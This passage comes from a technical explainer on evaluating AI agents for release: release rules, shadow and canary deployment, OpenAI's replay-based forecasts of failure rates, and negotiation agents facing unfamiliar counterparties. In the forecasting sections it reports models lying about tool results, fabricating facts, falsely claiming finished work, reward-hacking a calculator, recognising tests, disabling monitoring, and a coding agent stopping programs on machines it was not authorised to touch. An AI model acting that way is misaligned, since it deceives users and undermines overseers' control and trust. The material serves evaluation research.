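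The worst-group score is reliable only with enough runs in each group. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time with each of eight seller types, and the developer runs 20 orders per type. There is a 47% chance that the measured success rate for at least one type will be 85% or less.

Cost-weighted loss is closest to what the company cares about, but a rare and expensive failure can account for most of it. If the agent reveals bank details once in 5,000 orders and each case costs $50,000, that adds $10,000 per 1,000 orders, more than twice the cost of all Q's other failures. A test of 2,000 orders has a 67% chance of containing no such case, and the calculated loss would then omit that $10,000.

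There are still good reasons to want one number. A developer who tries 20 versions of the instructions has to rank them somehow, and an automatic release system must return a single answer. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that turns five measures into a decision to promote, hold or roll back. In its case study, the system caught severe regressions early without holding up releases. A rule fixed in advance also stops a team from choosing the measure on which its favourite did best after seeing the results. Checking many measures separately also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent measures that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, an unchanged agent will fail at least one in about 64% of test runs.

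An aggregate score is fine for ranking versions during development. For a release decision, it should come with its interval, the mix of orders behind it, the results for each group, the grader's error rates and the number of runs without a verdict. Zeloni and colleagues state in their reports whether the weights follow the test set or live traffic, because their test sets often contain extra critical cases. Some failures also have to be handled separately from the average. In their system, a leak of personal data blocks a release however good the other results are.

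### A release rule for the purchasing agent

The company could write down this rule before the test:

1. The agent overspends on none of 2,000 different orders, drawn from recent traffic. This puts the 95% upper bound on its overspending rate at 0.15%.
2. The agent succeeds in at least 180 of 200 orders with each of the eight seller types. Rare types need extra runs to reach 200, and these don't count towards the first condition.
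3. The new agent and the current one run the same 2,000 orders with the same seeds. The 95% interval for the change in success rate must lie entirely above −2 points.

For the third condition, only orders where the two agents get different results matter. *AgentDevel* (2026) bases its release decision on counts of these flips, from pass to fail and from fail to pass. Suppose that 90 orders flip to failure and 120 flip to success. The new agent gains 30 orders, or 1.5 points. With n orders, b flips in one direction and c in the other, the standard error is:

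standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is 0.72 points, so the interval runs from 0.1 to 2.9 points and the agent meets the condition. Somebody should still read the 90 new failures, because they may have a common cause.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends McNemar's test, which also uses only the flips but checks for any difference between the two agents. "No significant difference" is not enough for a release, because a much worse agent could easily get that result with 50 orders. The interval in the third condition would be too wide to pass with that many orders.

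The rule can wrongly pass a bad candidate. An agent with a true success rate of 88% with one seller type has about a 23% chance of succeeding in at least 180 of 200 test orders. An agent that overspends on 0.15% of orders has a 5% chance of not overspending at all in the test. If the developer keeps resubmitting that agent with trivial changes, the chance that at least one of ten attempts shows no overspending is 40%, even with fresh orders each time. The release record should therefore include failed attempts. An agent could also pass because the simulated sellers are too cooperative or the grader misses split orders, and larger samples won't correct either fault.

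Good candidates can fail too, even an agent that overspends on only 0.02% of orders, far below the limit, succeeds 93% of the time with every seller type, and is exactly as good as the current agent.

| Condition | Chance that this agent fails it |
|---|---|
| No overspending in 2,000 orders | 33% |
| 180 successes out of 200 with all eight types | 29% |
| Interval above −2 points, with about 210 flips | 21% |

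If the conditions were independent, this agent would pass all three only about 38% of the time. The company can wrongly block fewer releases by running more orders. With about 3,160 orders instead of 2,000, it could allow one overspent order and keep the same upper bound of 0.15%. This agent's chance of failing the first condition would then fall from 33% to 13%. The company has to choose the larger test before it starts, because switching after seeing one overspent order would weaken the guarantee.

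Zeloni and colleagues simulated this trade-off for smaller tests. Their bad candidate was five points worse than the current system in every category. A rule that accepted any measured drop of up to three points promoted this candidate in 42% of tests with 20 cases and 29% of tests with 200. Their own rule calculates the probability that the true drop exceeds three points and sends doubtful candidates to people. It promoted the bad candidate in 33% of tests with 20 cases and 22% of tests with 200, but it also blocked or sent to review 24–49% of unchanged candidates, depending on the number of cases. The simulation drew the two systems' results independently, so pairing the runs could improve these figures.

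A person should review any candidate that fails narrowly. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes three outcomes: deploy, block, and manual review, which applies when tests are inconclusive or coverage is low. For the purchasing agent, the reviewer would read the trace of the single order that was overspent. If the agent ignored an exchange rate, the developer should fix that and test again, whatever the upper bound is.

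### Shadow running

A candidate that passes still shouldn't start buying for everyone right away. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual stages as offline tests, simulations and replay, then shadow running, a limited release, and full release once the team has tested its monitoring and its way of switching back to the previous version.

In shadow running, the new agent receives live requests alongside the current agent, but nobody acts on its output. When an office manager orders headsets, the current agent negotiates as usual. The new agent sees the same request, catalogue and seller messages and writes what it would do next. The developer records this response but doesn't send it to the seller. The new agent's order tool must be a dummy so that it can't place a second, real order. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running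 for high-risk uses in medicine and research, where it lets a team check accuracy without risk to patients.

Shadow running is much like prefix replay on today's traffic, which includes things missing from the logs. The new agent receives requests with attached files, even if the logging program would have dropped them, and deals with sellers that joined last week and a catalogue that has changed its format. The developer also finds out how the agent handles the load on a busy morning. If the company places 200,000 orders a year, two weeks of shadow running cover about 7,700 of them.

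However, sellers never receive the new agent's messages, so shadow running has the same limit as prefix replay. Each response is evidence about one decision, and the final price the new agent would have reached remains unknown.

### Releasing to a small share of traffic

In a limited release, often called a canary, the new agent handles a small share of orders for real and the current agent handles the rest. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests starting with 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24–48 hours and switching back if success rates or user satisfaction fall. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a similar release with about 10% of traffic and an automatic switch back.

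The limited release is the first time real sellers answer the new agent's own messages, so *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats a live trial as different evidence from a simulation. The release can show what prices these sellers agree to, how often they walk away, and whether the goods arrive as described. It can also bring complaints from office managers, which no replay would produce.

Two days may be too short for this. The company places about 550 orders a day, so a 5% share gives the new agent about 55 orders in 48 hours. If it overspends on 1% of orders, there is a 58% chance that it won't overspend on any of those 55. Handling 2,000 orders at that share would take about ten weeks. The company should therefore set the length of the limited release in orders instead of hours. A short release mainly catches gross faults and limits their damage, and switching back doesn't cancel orders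 the agent has already placed.

The company should assign orders to the two agents at random, because a new agent that gets only easy orders will look good. The analysis must also allow for repeat customers and sellers. Ren and Ahn randomly split their agent's users into two halves 4,000 times and compared the halves, with no change to the agent. A test that treated every turn of conversation as independent found at least one false difference in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift the results. A test that grouped turns by user, with adjusted thresholds, found one in 4.5% of them. This second test still had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point rise in failed turns, but a rise in repeated requests had to reach 18 points to have the same chance of being detected. If three large sellers handle half the company's orders, the purchasing agent's results will cluster by seller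 in the same way.

The company should write down its conditions for stopping before the first live order. For example, it could stop after any confirmed overspending, or if success falls by five points after 500 orders.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports higher customer satisfaction for five agents whose developers used both offline simulation and live comparisons. Live comparisons take time, so a team with good offline results may want to skip them. Schultzberg derives a rule for when a team can do so, based on how well earlier offline gains predicted live gains. In an invented example where offline gains predict live gains fairly well and the risk of a wrong decision is limited to 10%, a team following the rule releases 14% of changes directly, rejects 6% and sends the other 80% to a live test. When Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 real headline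 changes, where the offline score predicted clicks poorly, every change went to a live test.

If the company also skips the live comparison for every agent that scores well in replay, it never learns how those agents would have compared with their predecessors on live orders, so it lacks the data to tell when the rule has stopped working. Schultzberg's remedy is to run a live comparison on a random share of the changes that pass. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) supports continued checking because new tools and new user behavior can make test traffic out of date.

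## How well replay has predicted behaviour after release

Replay results can justify a release only if earlier replay results have matched live behaviour. In an unusually detailed check published by OpenAI, Williams and colleagues used a replay method called Deployment Simulation to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then counted the same failures after release. In the one case where they made the forecasts before seeing the outcomes, most were within a factor of two of the real rate. Overall, though, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

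### From old conversations to a forecast

Deployment Simulation is a form of prefix replay with five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the new responses to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
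4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and count. If 16 of 100,000 responses show a failure, the forecast is 16 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four reasoning models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. The team tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were forms of misalignment, such as lying about the results of a tool. The team made 20 forecasts for each of the three later models, 60 in all.

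The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts are retrospective, because both models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until April 21, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome. In its summary, OpenAI calls these forecasts pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision.

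The sample left out business customers, OpenAI employees, users who don't share their data, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and software that calls the model directly. The team measured the live rates on traffic filtered the same way, so the comparison can't show how accurate the forecasts would be for the excluded traffic.

### Which failures become more common

Williams and colleagues first checked whether replay predicted if failure rates would rise or fall. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the 20 failures, so there were 27 comparable cases over three releases. In 13 of them, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did in seven.

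Replay's advantage over the difficult prompts is less impressive when the cases are examined one by one. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test couldn't detect a change. Replay also missed one of the other three. In the remaining two, both about violent crime, the difficult prompts predicted the wrong direction of change and replay predicted the right one. Some of the changes also rest on very few conversations. Extremism fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which is a drop from roughly four cases to two in samples of about 200,000.

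Replay was wrong in only one case, but the error was large. With GPT-5.2, the actual rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, while the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8.

A developer also can't know in advance which live rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. When the change was smaller, replay got the direction right in eight of 14 cases and the difficult prompts got it right in nine, about what guessing would achieve. This is partly because some changes were too small for their direction to mean much. For example, self-harm failures went from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

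Before release, the developer sees only the forecast change. According to the published rates, the simulated rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases. The live rate then moved in the same direction in ten of those 12 cases, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in seven. A large forecast change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but in this sample a large live change followed only a little more than half the time.

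### How often each failure occurs

Williams and colleagues measure forecast error by dividing the larger of the forecast and live rates by the smaller. If the live rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both off by a factor of 1.5. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5.

These are some of the blinded forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

| Failure | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's live rate | GPT-5.4's live rate |
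|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it hadn't | 281.2 | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best result in the study. The rate more than tripled, and replay predicted the new level almost exactly. The forecast for fabricated facts was less than half the live rate, and GPT-5.2's rate would have been a much closer estimate.

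Across all 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. This is weak evidence that replay forecasts well, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from model to model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for repeating the GPT-5.2 rates. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, but the largest error is a factor of 21 for replay and about five for the old rates.

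The team's planned test gave a similar result. It scores each forecast with a penalty that grows as the forecast makes the live outcome more surprising. If p is the forecast and r is the live rate, then:

penalty = −[r × log(p) + (1 − r) × log(1 − p)]

When forecasts are off by the same factor, a failure that is 100 times as common adds about 100 times as much to the average error, so a few common failures dominate the average. Compared with the old rates, replay did better on lying about tools and worse on fabricated facts, by almost the same amount. Most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking, and replay was slightly worse than the old rates overall.

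The table shows the result at each stage. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favorable to replay if neither method were better.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better on 11 of 20 failures, p = 0.64 | Better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, after the improvements | Better on 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better on 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
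| After corrections | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better on 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The corrections came after the team had seen the outcomes, and they made replay look worse. One fixed a mistake that had weakened the difficult-prompts forecasts. The other fixed GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which had been mistyped as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues report all three stages and say that the last p-value, 0.047, doesn't count as confirmation. The forecasts that OpenAI had before the release didn't significantly beat either alternative.

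The difficult prompts were also a weak baseline for predicting rates, because the team converted their scores to live rates by fitting a line for each failure to only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the live rate was 11.4.

The old rates did well largely because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Replay was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 failures whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less. Replay is therefore more useful when a new model behaves very differently from the last one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast. But nobody can tell before release which failure rates will change that much.

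### Changed traffic and a faulty rebuild

A forecast can fail because live conversations differ from the old ones, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions under which the model works. After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying the model on its own live conversations.

Suppose the company does the same with its purchasing agent, and budget leaks occur at these rates:

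| Measurement | Leaks per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|
| New agent, live | 40 |
| New agent, replayed on its own live orders | 20 |
| New agent, replayed on the old agent's orders (the forecast) | 25 |

The first two rows have the same agent and the same orders, so apart from chance the gap between them must come from the rebuilt environment, which halves the rate. The last two rows have the same agent and environment, so their gap comes from the change in orders, which raises the rate by 25%. These errors partly cancel, and the live rate is 1.6 times the forecast. A company that looked only at the forecast would underestimate how badly its replay reproduces live conditions.

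For GPT-5.4, the rebuilt environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the replay, as an engineering shortcut, generated responses through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this, but tools whose results change over time are a harder problem.

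Preparing the data can also distort the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, forecast a rise in fabricated facts but warned that removing personal details from the conversations might be causing false alarms. Similarly, if the purchasing company replaced sellers' names with codes before a replay, an agent that wrote a seller's real name from the catalogue might appear to have invented it.

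The small effect of changed traffic is more surprising, because inheriting another model's conversation often reversed the verdict in the TurnFlow experiment. But a rate can stay accurate when many individual verdicts change, if about as many change in each direction. Successive ChatGPT models also probably write fairly similar replies. Williams and colleagues warn that their result doesn't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the new purchasing agent can pay deposits and the old one couldn't, their orders may differ much more than GPT-5.4's conversations differed from GPT-5.2's.

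If the replay environment distorts the old and new models' failure rates by the same factor, the developer can correct for it. Replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations gave 37.6 harassment failures per 100,000, although its live rate was 56.0. Replaying GPT-5.4 gave 36.5, about 3% lower. Reducing the live rate of 56.0 by the same proportion gives a forecast of 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. Across the nine types of failure for which the paper gives all the necessary rates, the correction reduces the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25, although it makes some forecasts worse.

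The live rate also changes over time. A model's failure rates typically varied more from week to week within one deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during the deployment. The team thinks sampling conversations only from the most recent weeks might have worked better than sampling from a long period. They measured GPT-5.4's live rates over just two weeks, starting a week after release, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts were after that.

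### What one new failure shows about the audit

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that scores well in training but isn't what its developers wanted.

The team later ran its audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have detected calculator hacking before release. Replay can therefore find a failure that is absent from the old conversations, because the new model writes the final response. For the purchasing agent, a replay could show that a new version invents competing offers to get a discount, even if the old version never did.

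This is still only one detection, and the team already knew what there was to find. An audit that catches only 5% of new failures would have a 5% chance of catching the single one in this sample, so one success out of one cannot rule out a catch rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level. Calculator hacking was also the most frequent form of misalignment in the study, which made it easier to find. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence.

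The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's live conversations, which matches the team's forecast that none would occur above the detection threshold of about 0.003%. An audit that consistently missed some kind of deception would have produced the same result.

Detecting a failure is also easier than predicting its rate. The graders already had instructions for spotting calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, yet the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. A company that expected 17 bad orders in a million and got 352 might have approved a release it would otherwise have stopped. Williams and colleagues say errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

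### Whether the model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. To measure how recognizable the replays were, the team had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and classify each as real use or a test. GPT-5.2 had also written the responses, but it judged the conversations in a new context. It labelled 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 98.9–100% of conventional evaluations.

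Williams and colleagues found that the judge relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations that it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about how someone would grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replays. In conventional evaluations, the share ranged from 0.84% for one set of questions to 76% for tests that tempt the model to cheat.

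The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* goes further than the measurements support when it concludes that the model doesn't realize it is in a test. The measurements show only that replays looked about as much like tests to this judge as real chats did. They cover one model on its own past conversations, and a model could notice that it is being tested without writing that down.

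Agents may be more likely to notice that they are being tested when their tools are simulated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff, in which a language model simulated the tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%. That traffic came from several models, so part of the difference may be that Astra suspects a test more often in live use too. Astra's own live rate would be a fairer comparison.

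In the replay, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so openly expressed suspicion of being tested doesn't explain the improvement, although unexpressed suspicion still could.

### Replay without private logs

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's recent conversations, so they can't repeat the main study. OpenAI's team tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models.

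Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write the last response in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of live failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given failure less often in live use, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

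This suggests that old public conversations can show roughly which failures are common, but are a weak basis for choosing between two models. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

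*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a broader version with five models and 19 kinds of failure. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. Replaying WildChat conversations produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its live rate, although the conversations are older than the behavior. For six failures connected with tools and longer tasks, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times the size of the others, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6 times that they give for all eight kinds of misalignment. Larger errors on these six failures are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages.

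They also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. For 11 of the models, the order almost exactly matched published results from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented conversations. But both rankings come from tests, so their agreement doesn't show that either predicts live behavior. A purchasing company would find such a comparison even harder to make, since it would need a public collection of negotiations between buying and selling agents.

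### Later releases and coding agents

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has had difficulty checking them. The GPT-5.5 card described the method as experimental and its biases as sometimes significant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company couldn't fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed its simulation too much. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority.

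The simulation seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. This measures only the error from the rebuilt environment, not how well OpenAI predicted the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose users and conversations may differ.

The GPT-5.6 card also reports which forecast changes are statistically significant, using a 10% threshold for each type of failure without adjusting for the number of types. It lists four, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, and some may be false alarms.

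For agents, the most relevant evidence comes from OpenAI's replay of coding tasks from its own staff. The replay predicted that seriously unwanted actions would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. In one live case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and stopped programs running on them.

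This is encouraging because coding agents use many tools and their actions have lasting effects. But it is a looser check than the one for GPT-5.4. Some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of Sol, so they were closer to its later work than tasks from an older model would have been. Staff at an AI company also aren't typical users. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about its internal use and warns against reading them as a measure of safety elsewhere.

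OpenAI collected the data, built the graders and checked the forecasts in all of these studies. The forecasts cover only single responses, so they have the usual limits of prefix replay. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That result may hold for chat failures that a grader can recognize in one response, but it is little evidence about how a model will behave with sellers who change their offers after each message. None of the forecasts involved counterparties that learn to exploit the model.

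Offline scores can also predict live results poorly, as they did for Schultzberg's headlines. A company therefore can't assume that OpenAI's error of 1.5 times applies to its own agent, and has to measure that agent's error itself.

### Checking the purchasing agent's forecasts

The company can adapt OpenAI's procedure and avoid some of its problems:

1. Replay the current agent on its own recent orders and compare the failure rates with the live ones. This measures the error from the rebuilt environment before the new agent exists. If the replay shows 15 budget leaks per 10,000 messages and the live rate is 30, the company should repair the replay first.
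2. Write down a forecast for every failure next to the current agent's live rate. Date the list, and don't revise it after release.
3. Save the graders, including the version of the model behind them, together with the whole replay system.
4. After release, grade the live orders over a period chosen in advance. Have people check a sample from both the replay and the live orders.
5. Replay the new agent on its own live orders to separate the effect of changed orders from that of the environment.
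6. Compare the errors with those from assuming no change, and keep a record of all forecasts, including the bad ones.

The live period has to be long enough to contain failures. If there are *a* failures in the replay and *b* in the live orders, and the failures are independent, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two failure rates is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). With 50 failures in each, this is 0.2. If the replay's failure rate were wrong by a factor of 1.5, the logarithm would be off by 0.41, or about two standard errors, so the company would have a reasonable chance of noticing the error.

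If the agent overspends on one order in 1,000, the company would need about 50,000 orders to see 50 cases and check whether its forecast was accurate. At 550 orders a day, that would take about three months. Seven cases are enough to notice that the forecast was wrong by a factor of about three, and collecting them would take about 13 days.

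## Testing for live settings with several adapting parties

Sellers would gain from studying the purchasing agent's habits, because every dollar it gives away goes to them, whereas most ChatGPT users gain little from studying the model's habits. A replay score doesn't reflect how sellers would adapt, because the sellers in the test stay the same however often they meet the agent.

The score is an average over types of seller:

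test score = sum over all types c of q(c) × R(c)

Here q(c) is the share of test runs with sellers of type c, and R(c) is the agent's average result with them, such as its success rate or the price it pays. The live result will match the test result only if live sellers come in the same proportions, each type behaves as it did in the test, and the agent's result with one seller doesn't depend on who else is in the market.

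### How the live result departs from the score

A change in the mix of sellers is the easiest difference between the test and the live setting to correct for. A developer who has results for each type of seller, as for agent Q and its carton sellers, can put each type's share in the live setting into the formula.

The correction is harder when the agent's own results change the mix, for example because sellers that lost money on its orders stop replying. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated a similar effect with seven language models answering factual questions. In each round, five of ten simulated users chose a model to ask, and users came to prefer models that had answered correctly. Qwen3 had the best benchmark score. In the second 100 rounds, when all seven models were available, it drew 57.8% of the questions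 if it had been there from the start, but only 36.0% if it had just joined. With only ten users, the exact shares mean little, but a benchmark that asks each model the same questions in isolation can't show the effect of joining late.

Known sellers can also adapt to the agent. Suppose a new version of the purchasing agent opens at $900 for the 20 headsets, delivery included, and raises its offer by 5% after each refusal. The recorded sellers all accept at once, so in replay the agent pays $900 every time. A live seller that refuses once, perhaps by accident, receives an offer of $945. If that seller's agent keeps notes on past buyers, it may learn to refuse the opening offer in later sales.

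| Refusals so far | The agent's offer |
|---|---|
| 0 | $900.00 |
| 1 | $945.00 |
| 2 | $992.25 |
| 3 | $1,041.86 |

Sellers who learn to refuse three times push the offer to $1,042, which is over the $1,000 limit. An order tool that rejects any total above the limit would prevent the overspending, but sellers would then learn to stop after two refusals. The company would pay $992.25, about 10% more than in the test, and no alarm would go off because every order would be within the limit.

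Reweighting the recordings can't correct this error, because no recorded seller refused. A short limited release could miss it too. If the 55 orders of a two-day release go at random to 100 sellers, about nine in ten sellers will meet the agent at most once, which gives them almost no chance to learn.

A group of agents can produce results that don't appear when they are tested in pairs. Suppose Seller A has 20 headsets left, and two departments of a company each send a copy of the agent to buy 20. Tested one at a time, each copy buys them for $900. If both negotiate at once, the seller can refuse both until their offers reach $992.25, then sell to one. The company then gets only half the headsets it wanted, and at a higher price. The number of possible groups grows too quickly to test them all, so the developer has to choose groups in which the agents compete for something.

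### Counterparties the agent has not met before

A developer can measure part of this problem by keeping some counterparties out of development. The idea appeared earlier in Melting Pot, DeepMind's 2021 collection of multi-agent games, where researchers train agents in one group and then score them alongside agents from outside that group.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, apply the idea to negotiation and sales. They study reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a high reward. An agent that trains against one unchanging partner may learn that partner's weaknesses instead of learning to negotiate. They call the resulting gap the "static-counterpart mismatch":

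mismatch = J_train − J_deploy

J_train is the agent's average reward with its training partner, and J_deploy is its average reward with the counterparties it will meet after release. A developer who keeps rewriting the purchasing agent's instructions until one simulated seller gives good prices is doing similar training by hand.

Wang, Cai and colleagues also derive another way to write the gap. Let R be the reward from a training conversation, and let w be how many times as likely that conversation is with live counterparties. Then:

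mismatch = Cov(R, 1 − w)

The covariance is positive when live counterparties make the conversations with the highest rewards less likely. Suppose half of the simulated negotiations save the company $100 and the other half save $20, but with live sellers only a fifth save $100. The average saving falls from $60 to $36. The weights are 0.4 for the $100 negotiations and 1.6 for the others, and the covariance is 0.5 × 40 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−40) × (−0.6) = $24, which equals the fall in average saving.

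This formula works only if the training partner could have written everything that live counterparties write. (The paper states the condition the other way round.) The formula therefore can't account for sellers that learn to refuse three times if no simulated seller would do so.

To measure this directly, the researchers used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two agents divide books, hats and balls. Each agent has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they don't reach a deal. The researchers trained two agents, both built on a small Qwen model, against different fixed partners. Both agents then played 1,000 test scenarios with each partner listed here. The last column is the deal rate multiplied by the average value of the agent's deals, measured as a share of what it would get by taking everything.

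| Training partner | Partner in the test | Deals reached | Average value won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Same as in training | 89.7% | 68% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | GLM-5.2 | 79.4% | 29% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.6% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same as in training | 86.4% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | 88.4% | 52% |

When the agent that trained against Qwen faced unfamiliar partners, its deal rate fell by 10 to 30 percentage points and the value it won fell by more than half. It had apparently learned to get concessions that only its training partner would make. The agent that trained against DeepSeek did almost as well with its one unfamiliar partner as with DeepSeek. Training against a fixed partner therefore doesn't always cause such a drop, and a developer has to measure the effect for each agent.

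The paper's summary of the mismatch instead emphasizes a fall in the deal rate to 46.2–56.3% when each agent played a copy of itself. This is weaker evidence, because two hard bargainers may fail to agree without having learned anything specific to one partner. Even without this training, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached a deal with itself only 75.3% of the time. Playing against a copy is still a useful test if the same company might supply both the buyer's and seller's agents.

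As a remedy, Wang, Cai and colleagues trained both sides at once, so each faced a partner that kept changing. One of the two resulting agents won 55% of the possible value with its training partner and 56–57% with unfamiliar models. The other won 79% with its training partner but only 57–63% with unfamiliar models, so joint training didn't always remove the mismatch.

A second experiment shows how a developer who tests against only one fixed simulator might keep the worse agent. The agents had to persuade customers on the phone to accept further contact. When GPT-5.5 played 500 unfamiliar customer profiles, the jointly trained agent succeeded in at least one of three calls for 89.6% of the profiles, compared with 84.6% for the best agent trained against a fixed customer. But in checks against one fixed simulated customer during training, the jointly trained agent's success rate rose and then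 fell, while the rate under ordinary training rose and then leveled off.

None of the unfamiliar partners in these tests learned from one conversation to the next, so the results show how an agent copes with sellers it hasn't met but provide little evidence of how it would cope with sellers who have studied it.

### Markets with many agents

In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues ran markets with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer's gain is the value of the order minus its price, and an order has value only if it includes every item and feature the customer requested. When the customer agents received a list of the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain.

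As the results of an ordinary search grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, which makes a poor early proposal more likely, and the agents tend to accept early proposals. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The purchasing agent's developer should still vary the number of sellers, because a test with two sellers can't show whether the agent copes with 100.

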